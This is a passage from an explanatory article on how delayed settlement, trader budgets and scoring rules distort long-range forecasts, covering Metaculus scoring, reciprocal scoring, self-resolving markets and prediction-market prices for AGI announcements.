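On a ten-year question, the budget no longer matters because a trader stops after risking $11 of her $20, and a hundred more traders who agree with her would add nothing. If the question takes longer than about 12 years to resolve, nobody who believes the probability is 90% would trade at all.

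A bigger subsidy doesn't solve this, because raising L changes how much money it takes to reach the stopping price but leaves that price at q/R. A bigger subsidy does raise the dollar profit from each correct forecast, which may persuade someone to do the research. Paying interest on stakes changes the stopping price.

The sponsor's own wait is easier to deal with. If the settlement date is certain, the sponsor can spend about $43 on a ten-year bond that will grow to the $69 needed. But traders discount the prize at the same rate, so it is worth only about $43 to them today.

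### Questions with more than two outcomes

With two outcomes, a trader on a budget moves the price straight towards her belief and stops when her money runs out. Fortnow and Sami studied traders who maximize expected profit subject to a hard limit on their loss under any outcome. They proved that with three or more outcomes, under any scoring rule that meets mild smoothness conditions, these traders do not always move the forecast in a straight line towards their beliefs.

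A race between candidates A, B and C shows what can go wrong. All three are priced at 33.3 cents in a logarithmic market with L = 100. A trader with $20 believes their chances are 55%, 35% and 10%, so she thinks B is slightly underpriced. Her most profitable trade moves the prices as follows.

| Candidate | Starting price | Her belief | Price after her trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.3 cents | 55% | 44.4 cents |
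| B | 33.3 cents | 35% | 28.3 cents |
| C | 33.3 cents | 10% | 27.3 cents |

The trader spends her limited budget on A because it is the most underpriced. The three prices must add up to $1, so buying A lowers the other two, and B falls by five cents. With about $120, she could have moved all three prices to match her beliefs.

Her trade can also leave her beliefs unclear. Someone who believes the probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10% would use $20 to move the prices to 45.4, 27.3 and 27.3 cents. Someone who believes they are 70%, 10% and 20% would make the same trade, so later traders can't tell which belief was behind it, even if they know the trader's budget. Fortnow and Sami proved that such cases exist under any smooth proper rule when there are three outcomes. They also extended the straight-line result to pairs of independent yes-or-no events, such as whether a hurricane will strike a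 city this year and whether one will next year.

Under their remedy, the Scaled Scoring Mechanism, each trader submits a forecast and a deposit. The mechanism moves the price part of the way to her forecast and scales her payoff by the same fraction. This fraction is her deposit divided by the largest loss that any permitted move could cause. Her best strategy is then to report her true belief and deposit her whole budget, so the price always moves straight towards her belief. Fortnow and Sami describe this as a forced version of Kelly betting.

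However, the price moves much less. If the program keeps every probability at 1% or higher, the largest possible loss in the three-candidate market is about $458, so a $20 deposit moves prices only 4.4% of the way. A rises to 34.3 cents instead of 44.4. The trader can lose at most $5.25, but all $20 stays on deposit until settlement, which gives her another reason to stay out of a slow question. Fortnow and Sami also warn that the scheme depends on nobody depositing more than their true budget, which a trader could do by borrowing against the trade.

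### When small budgets add up

A sponsor may hope that many people with $20 each will together correct a price that none of them could correct alone. In *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015), Devanur, Dudík and colleagues call a market "budget additive" if two traders with the same belief move the price exactly as far as one trader with their combined budget.

The yes-or-no market above has this property. A trader with a $20 loss limit can multiply the probability of NO by e^(−0.2). Two such traders can together multiply it by e^(−0.4), and so can one trader with a $40 limit. Devanur and colleagues proved that any market maker of this general type is budget additive on a single yes-or-no question. A collection of independent questions, each with its own logarithmic market maker, is also budget additive. They describe this arrangement as the industry standard.

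Although the budgets of traders with the same beliefs add up, prices don't always move straight toward those beliefs. In the three-candidate race, four traders with $20 each who believe the chances are 55%, 35% and 10% have the same effect as one trader with $80. Together they leave B at 33.1 cents, slightly below its starting price of 33.3 cents, even though they all give it a 35% chance. A fifth such trader raises it above the starting price.

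The logarithmic rule differs from the quadratic rule, the market version of the Brier score, when contracts pay different amounts under different outcomes. Devanur and colleagues give an example with two contracts and three possible outcomes.

| | Contract X pays | Contract Y pays |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome 2 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Outcome 3 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

X starts at a price of 2.7 and Y at 0.9, and every trader believes X is worth 2.7 and Y is worth 1.8. Under the quadratic rule, one trader with a budget of 1.215 can bring the prices to these values. If three traders share the same total, with budgets of 0.09, 0.56 and 0.565, the prices end at about 2.56 for X and 1.71 for Y.

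The three traders fall short because they would lose money under different outcomes. The one with the smallest budget trades first and would lose money under outcomes 2 and 3 but gain 0.45 under outcome 1. The other two then reach their budget limits because of their possible losses under outcome 1. One person making all three trades could offset those losses with the earlier gain and keep trading, but separate traders can't pool their gains and losses this way.

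The logarithmic rule avoids this problem. A trader's loss under an outcome depends only on how far she lowers that outcome's probability, whatever the contracts pay. Each budget therefore limits the factor by which a trader can lower any probability, and the factors for successive budgets multiply to give the same limit as a single budget equal to their sum. This works whenever the payoffs are affinely independent, meaning that traders can combine the contracts and cash into a bet on any single outcome.

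Under the quadratic rule, the loss depends on the distances between the payoffs when they are plotted as points. The payoffs in the example form a triangle with an obtuse angle, so a trader's worst outcome can change as trading proceeds. Additivity holds under the quadratic rule in simpler cases, including an ordinary race between candidates and a set of independent yes-or-no questions. Devanur and colleagues showed that avoiding obtuse angles is enough for additivity and conjectured that it is also necessary.

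The results above are for traders who agree. When traders disagree, the order in which they arrive also matters. If a trader with $20 who believes 90% moves the price from 50 to 59 cents, and a trader with $20 who believes 40% follows, the price ends at 48.4 cents. If they arrive in the opposite order, it ends at 51.6 cents. On a question that settles tonight, the first trader may soon have money to trade again. On a ten-year question, she can't respond to the second trader unless she brings in new money, so the price tilts toward the belief of whoever still had cash at the end.

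### A cheaper market maker for the sponsor

Nueve and Waggoner (2025), in *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets*, kept the formula for the quoted price but changed what traders pay. Under the usual rule, a trader pays more than the quoted price on a large order because the price rises as she buys. Under their rule, she pays the quoted price plus a fee that grows with the square of the order's size. The fee is always at least as large as the extra amount she would have paid as the price rose, so for any given series of trades the sponsor loses no more than under the usual rule.

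The comparison holds the trades fixed, but traders would respond to the fee by trading less. In the logarithmic market with L = 100 and a price of 50 cents, a trader with unlimited money who believes the probability is 90% would stop buying at 69 cents because of the fee. A second trader with the same belief would raise the price to 77 cents, and a third to 81. Nueve and Waggoner proved that the price eventually reaches the shared belief, but this takes many trades, which is a drawback for a long-dated question that attracts only a few.

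A limited budget makes less difference. A trader with $20 moves the price to 58.5 cents, compared with 59.1 under the usual rule. Two such traders move it to 65.6 cents, slightly further than the 64.8 that one $40 trade would reach, because the fee penalises large orders. So this market isn't budget additive, but here splitting the money helps. Nueve and Waggoner tested budget-limited traders only in simulations, where the price always converged on the shared belief, and did so faster with larger budgets.

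### Polls whose scores arrive late

A forecaster in a poll without stakes has no money tied up, so the wait affects her only through the reward. Suppose a site pays $100 for each point of logarithmic score on a question that will resolve in exactly ten years, whatever happens. At a discount rate of 5% a year, every payment is worth 61% of its face value today. Multiplying every payment by the same positive factor doesn't change which report has the best expected score, so the rule is still proper.

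Delayed payment reduces the reward for research. Suppose an afternoon's reading would move a forecaster from 50% to either 70% or 30%, with equal chances. That raises her expected logarithmic score by 0.082, which is worth $8.23 if the site pays at once and $5.05 if it pays in ten years. If she values the afternoon at $6, she does the reading only for the question that pays at once and honestly reports 50% on the other.

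Honesty itself suffers when YES and NO pay at different times. This is common, because a question about whether something will happen by 2036 can resolve YES on any day before then but can't resolve NO until the deadline. Let d1 be today's value of a dollar paid when the question resolves YES, and d0 the value of a dollar paid when it resolves NO. A forecaster who believes q and reports r then maximises

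q × d1 × ln r + (1 − q) × d0 × ln(1 − r).

Setting the derivative to zero gives q × d1/r = (1 − q) × d0/(1 − r), so her best report is

r = q × d1 / [q × d1 + (1 − q) × d0].

If YES would pay after three years and NO after ten, then at a discount rate of 5% a year the discount factors are d1 = 0.864 for YES and d0 = 0.614 for NO. A forecaster who believes the probability is 50% does best by reporting 58%. If the event happens, she is penalized for a low report after three years. If it doesn't, she is penalized for a high report only after ten, so she gives that penalty less weight.

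The formula multiplies her odds by d1/d0, which is 1.41 here. A belief of 10% becomes a report of 13.5%, and 90% becomes 92.7%. The Brier score and every other strictly proper rule give the same result, because the two discounted weights act like probabilities once they are scaled to sum to one. A reader could recover her belief by dividing the reported odds by 1.41, but only if the reader knew her discount rate and when she expected each payment.

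The PredictionBook and Metaculus forecasts described earlier were too high, and more so for distant events, which is the direction this formula predicts. But people use PredictionBook to keep personal records, so impatience for a payment probably doesn't explain the bias there.

A site can restore honest reporting by holding all payments until the deadline. It could instead pay YES scores early and multiply both gains and losses by d0/d1, which is 0.71 in this example, but this works only for forecasters whose discount rate matches the one the site assumed.

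The same delays would keep a trader who must put up a stake out of the market at some prices. If she believes the probability of YES is 50%, she would pay up to 43 cents for YES and up to 31 cents for NO, so she buys neither when the YES price is between 43 and 69 cents. Her belief then doesn't affect the price, whereas the poll would still get a slightly distorted answer from her.

### How Metaculus scores long questions

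Metaculus scores forecasts at every moment a question is open. Its *Scores FAQ* describes two scores based on the logarithmic rule. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance, which is 50% on a yes-or-no question. A forecast of 80% earns +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. The Peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question, and the Peer scores on each question sum to zero.

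The site then averages each score over the time from the question's opening to its scheduled close. A forecast counts for as long as it stands. The time before a person's first forecast counts as zero, as does any time left after the event happens. If someone forecasts 80% from the start of a ten-year question and the event happens after three years, they score about +20 instead of +68.

This keeps the rule proper, though many users find it unfair. Suppose Metaculus averaged only over the time the question was actually open. Each forecast from the first year would then count more than three times as much if the event happened after three years as if it never happened. With d1 = 1/3 and d0 = 1/10 in the formula, a forecaster who believed 50% would do best by saying 77% at the start. Metaculus makes the same point with a question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. Without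 the zeros, people could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later.

The averaging rewards people who keep updating their forecasts. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening within ten years, and its chance of happening in any given year, if it hasn't happened already, stays the same. An honest forecast starts at 70%, drops to 45% after five years without the event, and reaches 21% after eight. A forecaster who keeps lowering the forecast this way gets an average Baseline score of about +6. Entering 70% and never updating it gives an average of about −8, which is worse than entering 50% and leaving it there, even though 70% was correct when it was entered.

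Metaculus acknowledges that people may score badly because they had no time to update, rather than because of poor judgement. It chose time-averaging because it wants the forecasts it shows the public to be up to date. Forecasters can limit the effect on their scores by withdrawing a forecast, after which they earn no score on the question until they enter a new forecast. The site also withdraws some forecasts automatically, under rules that Metaculus revised in June 2025.

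Rankings could bring back the problem of unequal delays that the scores avoid. Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* gives an example with ten five-year questions, each of which has a 50% chance of resolving YES this week and otherwise resolves NO after five years. An optimist who said 99% on all ten will have about five resolved questions and a perfect record next week. The other half of those forecasts were badly wrong, but this won't become clear until the five years are up.

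Metaculus assigns each question to a one-, two-, five- or ten-year leaderboard based on its scheduled dates, and keeps it there even if it resolves early. Otherwise, early successes would move to a shorter leaderboard and earn a medal before the failures came in. This also separates skill at long-range and short-range forecasting, but forecasters have to wait a decade to win a medal for ten-year questions.

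Metaculus uses another formula for cash prizes in tournaments. It adds up each person's Peer scores, gives nothing to anyone with a negative total, and divides the prize money among the rest in proportion to the square of their totals. Metaculus says this is essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions. With only one question, a forecaster who believed 60% could often do better by saying 99%, because a terrible score and a slightly negative one both win nothing. A tournament with only a few slow questions would be closer to the one-question case.

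Some questions never receive a score, because Metaculus rules the outcome ambiguous or annuls the question. Forecasters still do best by reporting their true beliefs if this is equally likely whichever way the event turns out. Otherwise the formula for unequal delays applies, with the chance of receiving a score in place of the discount factor. If half of the questions that would have resolved NO are annulled and none of those that would have resolved YES are, a forecaster who believes the probability is 50% does best by reporting 67%. Metaculus warns against questions that have no clear way to resolve NO. The best report on such a question is the highest number the site accepts, whatever the forecaster believes.

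A contest can avoid the need for constant updating by scoring forecasts as they stand on a single date. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* ranks entrants and divides $10,000 among them based on their forecasts as of 17 January 2026. Later updates count only towards the site's leaderboards. Someone with good judgement and one free weekend can therefore compete on equal terms with someone who checks the news every day. For a ten-year question, the same method would reward a careful initial forecast but give entrants no reason to revise it later.

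## Forecasts that settle very late or never

Some questions have no deadline, or depend on something that nobody will ever observe. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) worked out which guarantees hold for a market even if some of its bets never settle.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a market that trades mathematical statements, such as "the millionth digit of π is a 7". A share pays $1 if the statement is true. A program publishes more theorems every day, and these gradually settle the bets. Bets on statements that the axioms can neither prove nor refute never settle. The traders are also programs, and any program can take part if it runs reasonably fast and doesn't react abruptly to tiny price changes. Garrabrant and colleagues look for prices that no such program can exploit, meaning that none can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited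 loss.

### What an open bet is worth

A trader's wealth depends on how its open bets turn out, so Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings in every "world". A world assigns true or false to every statement in a way that the theorems published so far haven't ruled out. Suppose a trader spends $5 on ten shares of statement A at 20 cents and ten of statement B at 30 cents, and each share pays $1 if its statement is true. In the worst world both statements are false and the trader loses the $5. Then a theorem shows that at least one of them must be true. The shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world, so the trader has gained at least $5, even if nobody can ever prove A or B separately. Kalshi's Collateral Return uses a similar principle to free money from bets that can't all lose.

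A subroutine called the Budgeter gives each program a fixed budget and shrinks any order that could push the program's losses past it in some remaining world. A program with a $1 budget that has bought one share for 60 cents has 40 cents left in the worst world. If it then orders an unrelated share at 80 cents, the Budgeter cuts the order to half a share. An open bet therefore uses up budget until a theorem settles it or the program sells, much as it would tie up money on an exchange that requires full collateral.

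The market algorithm combines the orders of these budgeted programs, giving each a smaller weight than the last. On day n it sets prices at which the combined orders can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world, so their total gain never reaches $1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no single program can exploit the prices either.

This constrains prices even for statements that nobody can prove or refute. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a program could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must eventually settle. The final prices also obey the rules of probability. For example, if two statements can't both be true, the price of "one or the other" equals the sum of their prices. But these statements have no outcome to compare the prices with, so the theory guarantees only that the prices are consistent, not that they are accurate.

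The model also leaves out the cost of waiting. A program gives up no interest by holding a share, and it has unlimited time to make its profit.

### Why the bets must be spaced out

For statements that do get settled, Garrabrant and colleagues prove something closer to accuracy. Let pᵢ be the price of statement i on day i, and let xᵢ be 1 if the statement is provable and 0 if the axioms refute it. Weights wᵢ between 0 and 1 pick out which statements to count, and they must add up to infinity. The theorem, called "Unbiasedness From Feedback", gives conditions under which

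(sum of wᵢ(pᵢ − xᵢ)) / (sum of wᵢ) → 0,

so that prices are neither too high nor too low on average in the long run.

The main condition is that the counted statements are spaced far enough apart for the answer to each to be available by the time the market has to price the next. They must all come from a list of days f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, and a computer must be able to work out the truth of statement f(n) in time at most proportional to f(n + 1). If checking statement n takes about n² steps, a suitable list is 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Only five of the first 65,536 statements then count, and the theorem doesn't rule out a bias across the rest.

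The proof relies on the spacing to keep bets from overlapping. Suppose the counted prices were persistently too low. A program could put a small fraction of its current wealth into each counted statement and sell when the next one came up, by which time the price would be close to the true value. Betting this way, like a Kelly bettor, it would never lose more than its first dollar, while its wealth would grow without limit. That is a contradiction, because no program can exploit the market. If the bets overlapped, the program would have to place new ones before knowing how the old ones had turned out, and they might all fail together.

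Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the danger with statements in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the statements in each cluster are either all true or all false. If nobody can predict the clusters, 50 cents is the right price for each statement. But if the cluster of 1,000 turns out true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 statements are true, and the prices look far too low. If the next 10,000 statements are false, the prices look far too high. Without spacing, Garrabrant and colleagues can prove only that the average error keeps returning close to zero, not that it stays there.

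Long delays are less of a problem in theory if they have an upper limit. If one question opened every year and each took ten years to settle, a forecaster could sort them into ten series, with ten years between questions in each. The forecasts in each series would then be unbiased in the long run, and so would the forecasts as a whole. But after 50 years each series would contain only five questions. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) showed in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* that when delays have no upper limit, no method can be sure of approaching the best possible forecasts in general. They recovered a guarantee by judging forecasters only on sparse, independent subsets of their predictions, but it sets only very weak limits on how long the improvement takes.

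### Paying forecasters by the last forecast

A sponsor who can't wait for outcomes could pay people based on how their forecasts compare with something available sooner. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose using the last forecast in the same market.

People arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds her private evidence and enters a new forecast. After every report the market ends with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last k people receive a flat fee. Everyone else is paid as under a market scoring rule, with the last forecast standing in for the outcome. Someone who moved the forecast from p to r receives

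L × [z ln(r/p) + (1 − z) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))],

where z is the last forecast. With L = 100, a person who moved it from 50% to 60% would earn $18.23 under the ordinary rule if the event happened and lose $22.31 if it didn't. If the last forecast is 70%, she receives the average of those two amounts at 70% odds, which is $6.07. She can collect as soon as the market ends, even if the question is about 2080.

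Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody expects to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. They make five assumptions:

- Everyone cares only about expected payment and reasons by Bayes' rule, and everyone knows this.
- Everyone starts from the same beliefs about the outcome and about what evidence people might have.
- Different evidence always leads to a different forecast, so later forecasters can work out what an earlier one knew.
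- Once the outcome is fixed, each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's.
- Everyone's evidence carries at least some minimum of information, and no single piece is overwhelmingly strong.

Srinivasan and colleagues describe only the last of these as a departure from what theorists usually assume about prediction markets.

The flat fee for the last k people is meant to stop earlier forecasters from exaggerating. A forecaster earns more when she and the last forecaster agree on something close to certainty, so she might exaggerate to pull the last forecast with her. If enough people with independent evidence forecast in between, her influence fades and she no longer gains by exaggerating. The formula gives a sufficient number of people. If each person has one yes-or-no clue that is right 70% of the time, six are enough, because the only believable lie is to claim the opposite clue.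 Finer evidence makes smaller lies believable, so more people are needed. If neighbouring findings differ by only about 10% in the odds they imply, and each finding has at least a 5% chance of turning up whatever the outcome, the formula gives about 145. An obscure question about the distant future may never attract that many informed people.

Everyone repeating the same number is also an equilibrium, but forecasters earn more in the honest equilibrium. If they all repeat the same number, nobody improves on the previous forecast, so nobody earns anything.

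*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) makes a harsher objection, that ordinary markets settling at their own final price are bubbles, because a share is worth only what the next buyer will pay. It also describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market had predicted 75% of the results correctly. But the traders had expected to be paid on the real results, so their accuracy doesn't show how people trade when they know the market will settle at its own final price.

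Srinivasan and colleagues' design addresses part of this objection. Nobody knows when the market will end, so each person has to allow for being scored against a later forecaster who has more evidence. But this depends on the assumption that forecasters share starting beliefs. Suppose the crowd is at 60% because everyone trusts the same flawed model, and one person has good reason to believe 20%. With L = 100, she expects to make $33.48 by moving the forecast to 20% if the real outcome settles the market. If later forecasters ignore her and the last one says 60%, she loses $38.19. Under the five assumptions they wouldn't ignore her, because they could infer her evidence from her forecast, but in practice they may think she is wrong.

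Srinivasan and colleagues call empirical tests the most important next step. Earlier experiments with related methods had mixed results. The researchers also suggest a safer version in which a sponsor who knows enough trustworthy forecasters makes them the last k to report.

### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring relies on forecasters with strong track records. *Reciprocal Scoring*, by Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), divides them into two separate teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to coordinate on.

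Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can settle on an answer that took no careful work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. But if the other two know that one member always does the careful modelling, and expect such modelling to lead everyone to the same number, only the 500 million outcome is stable.

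In the first test, in June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather, about four weeks ahead. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another prizes for matching a panel of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in an earlier tournament. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. The table shows median errors relative to the control group's mean error, in standard deviations of that group's errors, so lower numbers are better.

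| Group | Error of central forecast | Error across the whole range given |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On central forecasts, paying people to match the panel worked as well as paying them for accuracy. On the full range of forecasts, it did slightly worse, and the difference was statistically significant. Both groups beat the lottery group.

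This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the intended use in one respect. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so people who tried to match them were predicting forecasts made with an incentive to be accurate. On a question that never settles, the other team is only trying to match yours.

The second study had no such anchor. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams didn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their forecasts of deaths without any new policy can be checked.

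| Year | Median forecast | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 280,000 | just under 379,000 |
| 2021 | 110,212 | just under 317,000 by 29 September |

So the two teams agreed on policies, but both made a large error about the pandemic itself. Reciprocal scoring can't penalise an error that both teams share. Karger and colleagues' mathematical model rules out shared errors by assuming that each forecaster's information is centred on the truth, with independent errors. Their practical solution is to choose forecasters whose records show little bias, so that none has a reason to shift her answer towards a mistake she expects the others to make. But forecasters with good records can still all misjudge something new.

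The method can also discourage people from using information that only they have. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will usually find the same information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But if each has a 1% chance, that figure rises to 61%. Even if one person finds the article, she still has to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

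Collusion is easier to guard against. Two friends on opposite teams could agree on an answer and skip the work, but organisers can hide who is on which team, read the discussions and score people against several teams instead of one. One person also can't move a team's median very far. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by an average they estimated at about 15%.

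The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring on questions about human extinction and other catastrophes, many of which look too far ahead for forecasters to be paid based on outcomes. It ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants forecast and discussed the questions in four stages, and were rewarded for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

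Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and experts didn't converge, although the organisers had hoped they would. Prizes and months of discussion evidently don't force people into agreement, which is some reassurance about herding. But the lasting disagreement creates another problem. When a superforecaster knows that the experts see a much higher risk, her own belief is no longer her best prediction of their forecast. Organisers then have to ask for her prediction and her belief separately, and the reward applies only to the prediction.

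In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose reciprocal scoring alongside ordinary accuracy scores. Forecasters would have to do well both on questions that settle and on predicting their peers' forecasts.

### Early signs and conditional questions

Another way to shorten the wait is to bet on something that will happen sooner and is linked to the distant event. Let E be the distant event and S an early sign. The probability of E is

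P(E) = P(S) × P(E if S) + [1 − P(S)] × P(E if not S).

Suppose event S has a 30% chance of happening within a year, and event E has a 40% chance if S happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Then P(E) is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 19%. A market on S can estimate P(S) while tying up money for only a year. If traders move P(S) from 30% to 50%, the forecast for E rises to 25%. At the end of the year, the forecast becomes 40% if S happened or 10% if it didn't.

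How much this helps depends on the gap between the two conditional probabilities. Here, learning whether S happened improves the expected Brier score for E by about 12%, from 0.154 to 0.135. If the conditional probabilities were 21% and 18%, the improvement would be only about 0.1%, and even a perfect market forecast of S would be almost no help in forecasting E. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe good stand-ins for long-run outcomes as elusive.

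The conditional probabilities are also distant forecasts, and the one-year market doesn't test them. Adding intermediate steps can compound the errors in them. If E requires four steps and each has an 80% chance once the previous one has happened, the probability of E is 41%. If each step really has a 90% chance, the probability is 66%.

Dividing the price of a contract on "both S and E" by the price of S can give a distorted estimate of P(E if S), because traders may have to wait ten years for the joint contract to pay. Traders who believe the probabilities above, can earn 5% a year elsewhere and get no interest on their stakes wouldn't trade the joint contract at any price between 7.4 and 22.3 cents. If S costs 30 cents, prices in that range imply a conditional probability of anything from 25% to 74%, when the true figure is 40%.

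Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose applying reciprocal scoring to the links as well, by asking forecasters to predict how informative their peers will judge a question to be. This rewards careful thought about which signs matter, but it brings back the risk that forecasters share an error. A simple check can also be done without peers. If a forecaster said that event E would have a 40% chance if sign S happened, her forecast for E should be near 40% once S happens, unless she has learned something else in the meantime.

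Conditional forecasts can also mislead people who use them to choose policies. Karger and colleagues give the example of forecasting COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. Governments are more likely to require masks when an outbreak is bad, so the forecast with a mandate can be higher even if everyone thinks masks save lives. Suppose a severe and a mild outbreak are equally likely, with 400,000 and 100,000 deaths without a mandate. A mandate would cut deaths by 10%, and it has an 80% chance of passing in the severe case and 20% in the mild one. The correct conditional forecasts are then 306,000 deaths with a mandate and 160,000 without.

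This is fine for somebody who only wants a warning sign, since a mandate is evidence of a bad outbreak. But anyone deciding whether to impose a mandate needs to know what would happen if the government introduced it immediately and nothing else changed, which is the question Karger and colleagues ask. Nobody can observe the answer if the government doesn't introduce the policy, so they need reciprocal scoring.

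### Whether short-range skill carries over

Choosing trusted forecasters by their track records makes sense only if people who are good at near-term questions are also good at distant ones. There is decent evidence that skill lasts. The superforecasters in the 2021 experiment had earned their title in an earlier tournament, and they were still clearly more accurate than the other groups. But they spent a median of 135 minutes on the survey, compared with 41 for the group paid for accuracy, so effort may explain part of their lead. The experiment also didn't test whether their skill extends to distant questions, because every question settled within four weeks.

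The persuasion tournament offers a somewhat longer test. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had settled. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, though individual questions could favour one group. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts had given a 21.4% chance to the score that AI models later reached on a mathematics test called MATH, while superforecasters had given it 9.3%. Someone who initially trusted both groups equally would, by Bayes' rule, give the experts about 70% of the weight after that question alone. But the groups' similar overall accuracy gives little reason to favour either one on the distant risks they disagree about.

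Even a clear winner would have shown only that it was better at forecasting up to three years ahead. The tournament can't yet test whether the same people are also better at forecasting 30 or 80 years ahead, because those questions are still open.

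## What this means for forecasts of AI outcomes

A bet on an AI event a few weeks away can attract far more money than a bet on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a person. The Information, a technology news site, reported in late 2025 that bets on the release of one OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* listed about $78,000 of trading in June 2026 on a Polymarket contract about AGI. A product launch also gets more news coverage, so the longer wait may not be the main reason for the difference.

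### Contracts and questions on advanced AI

The prices and forecasts in this table come from different months, and only the Kalshi and Polymarket contracts involve real money.

| Question | Platform | Price or forecast | Closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI announce AGI before 2027? | Polymarket | 12 cents (June 2026) | End of 2026 |
| The same question | Kalshi | 15 cents (April 2026) | End of 2026 |
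| Before 2028? | Kalshi | 26 cents (April 2026) | End of 2027 |
| Before 2030? | Kalshi | 44 cents (April 2026) | End of 2029 |
| Will Anthropic be worth $1.50–1.75 trillion when it goes public? | Polymarket | 65.5 cents (November 2026) | End of 2027 |
| Will AGI arrive before 2036? | Manifold | About 50% (late 2025) | – |
| When will the first weakly general AI appear? | Metaculus | September 2027 (forecast in 2026) | When it appears |
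| When will the first general AI appear? | Metaculus | November 2030 (forecast in 2026) | When it appears |

The Kalshi prices are from *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page by Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that offers Kalshi's contracts. YES pays if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is also the source used to verify the outcome. A trader could therefore be right that AGI will exist by 2029 and still lose, because OpenAI didn't announce it or another company built it first. YES would also pay if OpenAI announced that it had attained AGI with a system that few other people would call AGI.

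The Anthropic contract has a much clearer outcome. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed $319,365 of trading across all its price ranges in early November 2026. That figure is a trading total, so the money tied up at any one time is smaller.

Kalshi pays 3.5% interest on its AGI contracts. Polymarket's holding reward covered only political questions in March 2026, so people who bet on AI outcomes there earned nothing on their stakes while they waited.

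About 1,900 people have forecast the date of general AI on Metaculus. Their central date is November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The central date has also moved quickly. It was April 2033 on 26 February 2026, according to a copy of the question kept by Longterm Wiki.

### What the prices rule out

If a contract has three years to go and traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere, the no-trade range is about 12 points wide at any price. The next table shows the range for two of the contracts, calculated from the date of each price and assuming traders hold to the deadline.

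| Contract | Price | Wait | Beliefs kept out without interest | With 3.5% interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, AGI announced before 2030 | 44 cents | 3 years 8 months | 35% to 51% | 43% to 45% |
| Polymarket, AGI announced before 2027 | 12 cents | 7 months | 10.0% to 12.3% | Not paid |

The price would not be 44 cents if everybody believed the chance was 20%, because they would all want NO and nobody would sell it to them at 56 cents. But if traders earn no interest, the price could be 44 cents whether most of them believe the chance is 37% or 49%. The interest Kalshi pays removes most of this ambiguity for traders whose alternative is a 4% bond.

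The uncertainty is greater about when the announcement will come. Subtracting Kalshi's price of 26 cents for "before 2028" from its 44 cents for "before 2030" gives an 18% chance of an announcement in 2028 or 2029. But without interest, the no-trade range for the earlier deadline runs from 21% to 28%. Combining this range with the one for the later deadline, the chance for those two years could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

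For the Anthropic contract, the bid-ask spread discourages trading as much as the wait for settlement does. Buying YES cost 68.3 cents and buying NO cost 37.3 cents, or $1.056 for the pair. Even if the contract had settled the next day, traders who put the probability between 62.7% and 68.3% would have had no reason to trade. If they expected to wait until the end of 2027 and could earn 4% elsewhere, that range would have widened to between 61% and 71%.

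### When YES and NO pay at different times

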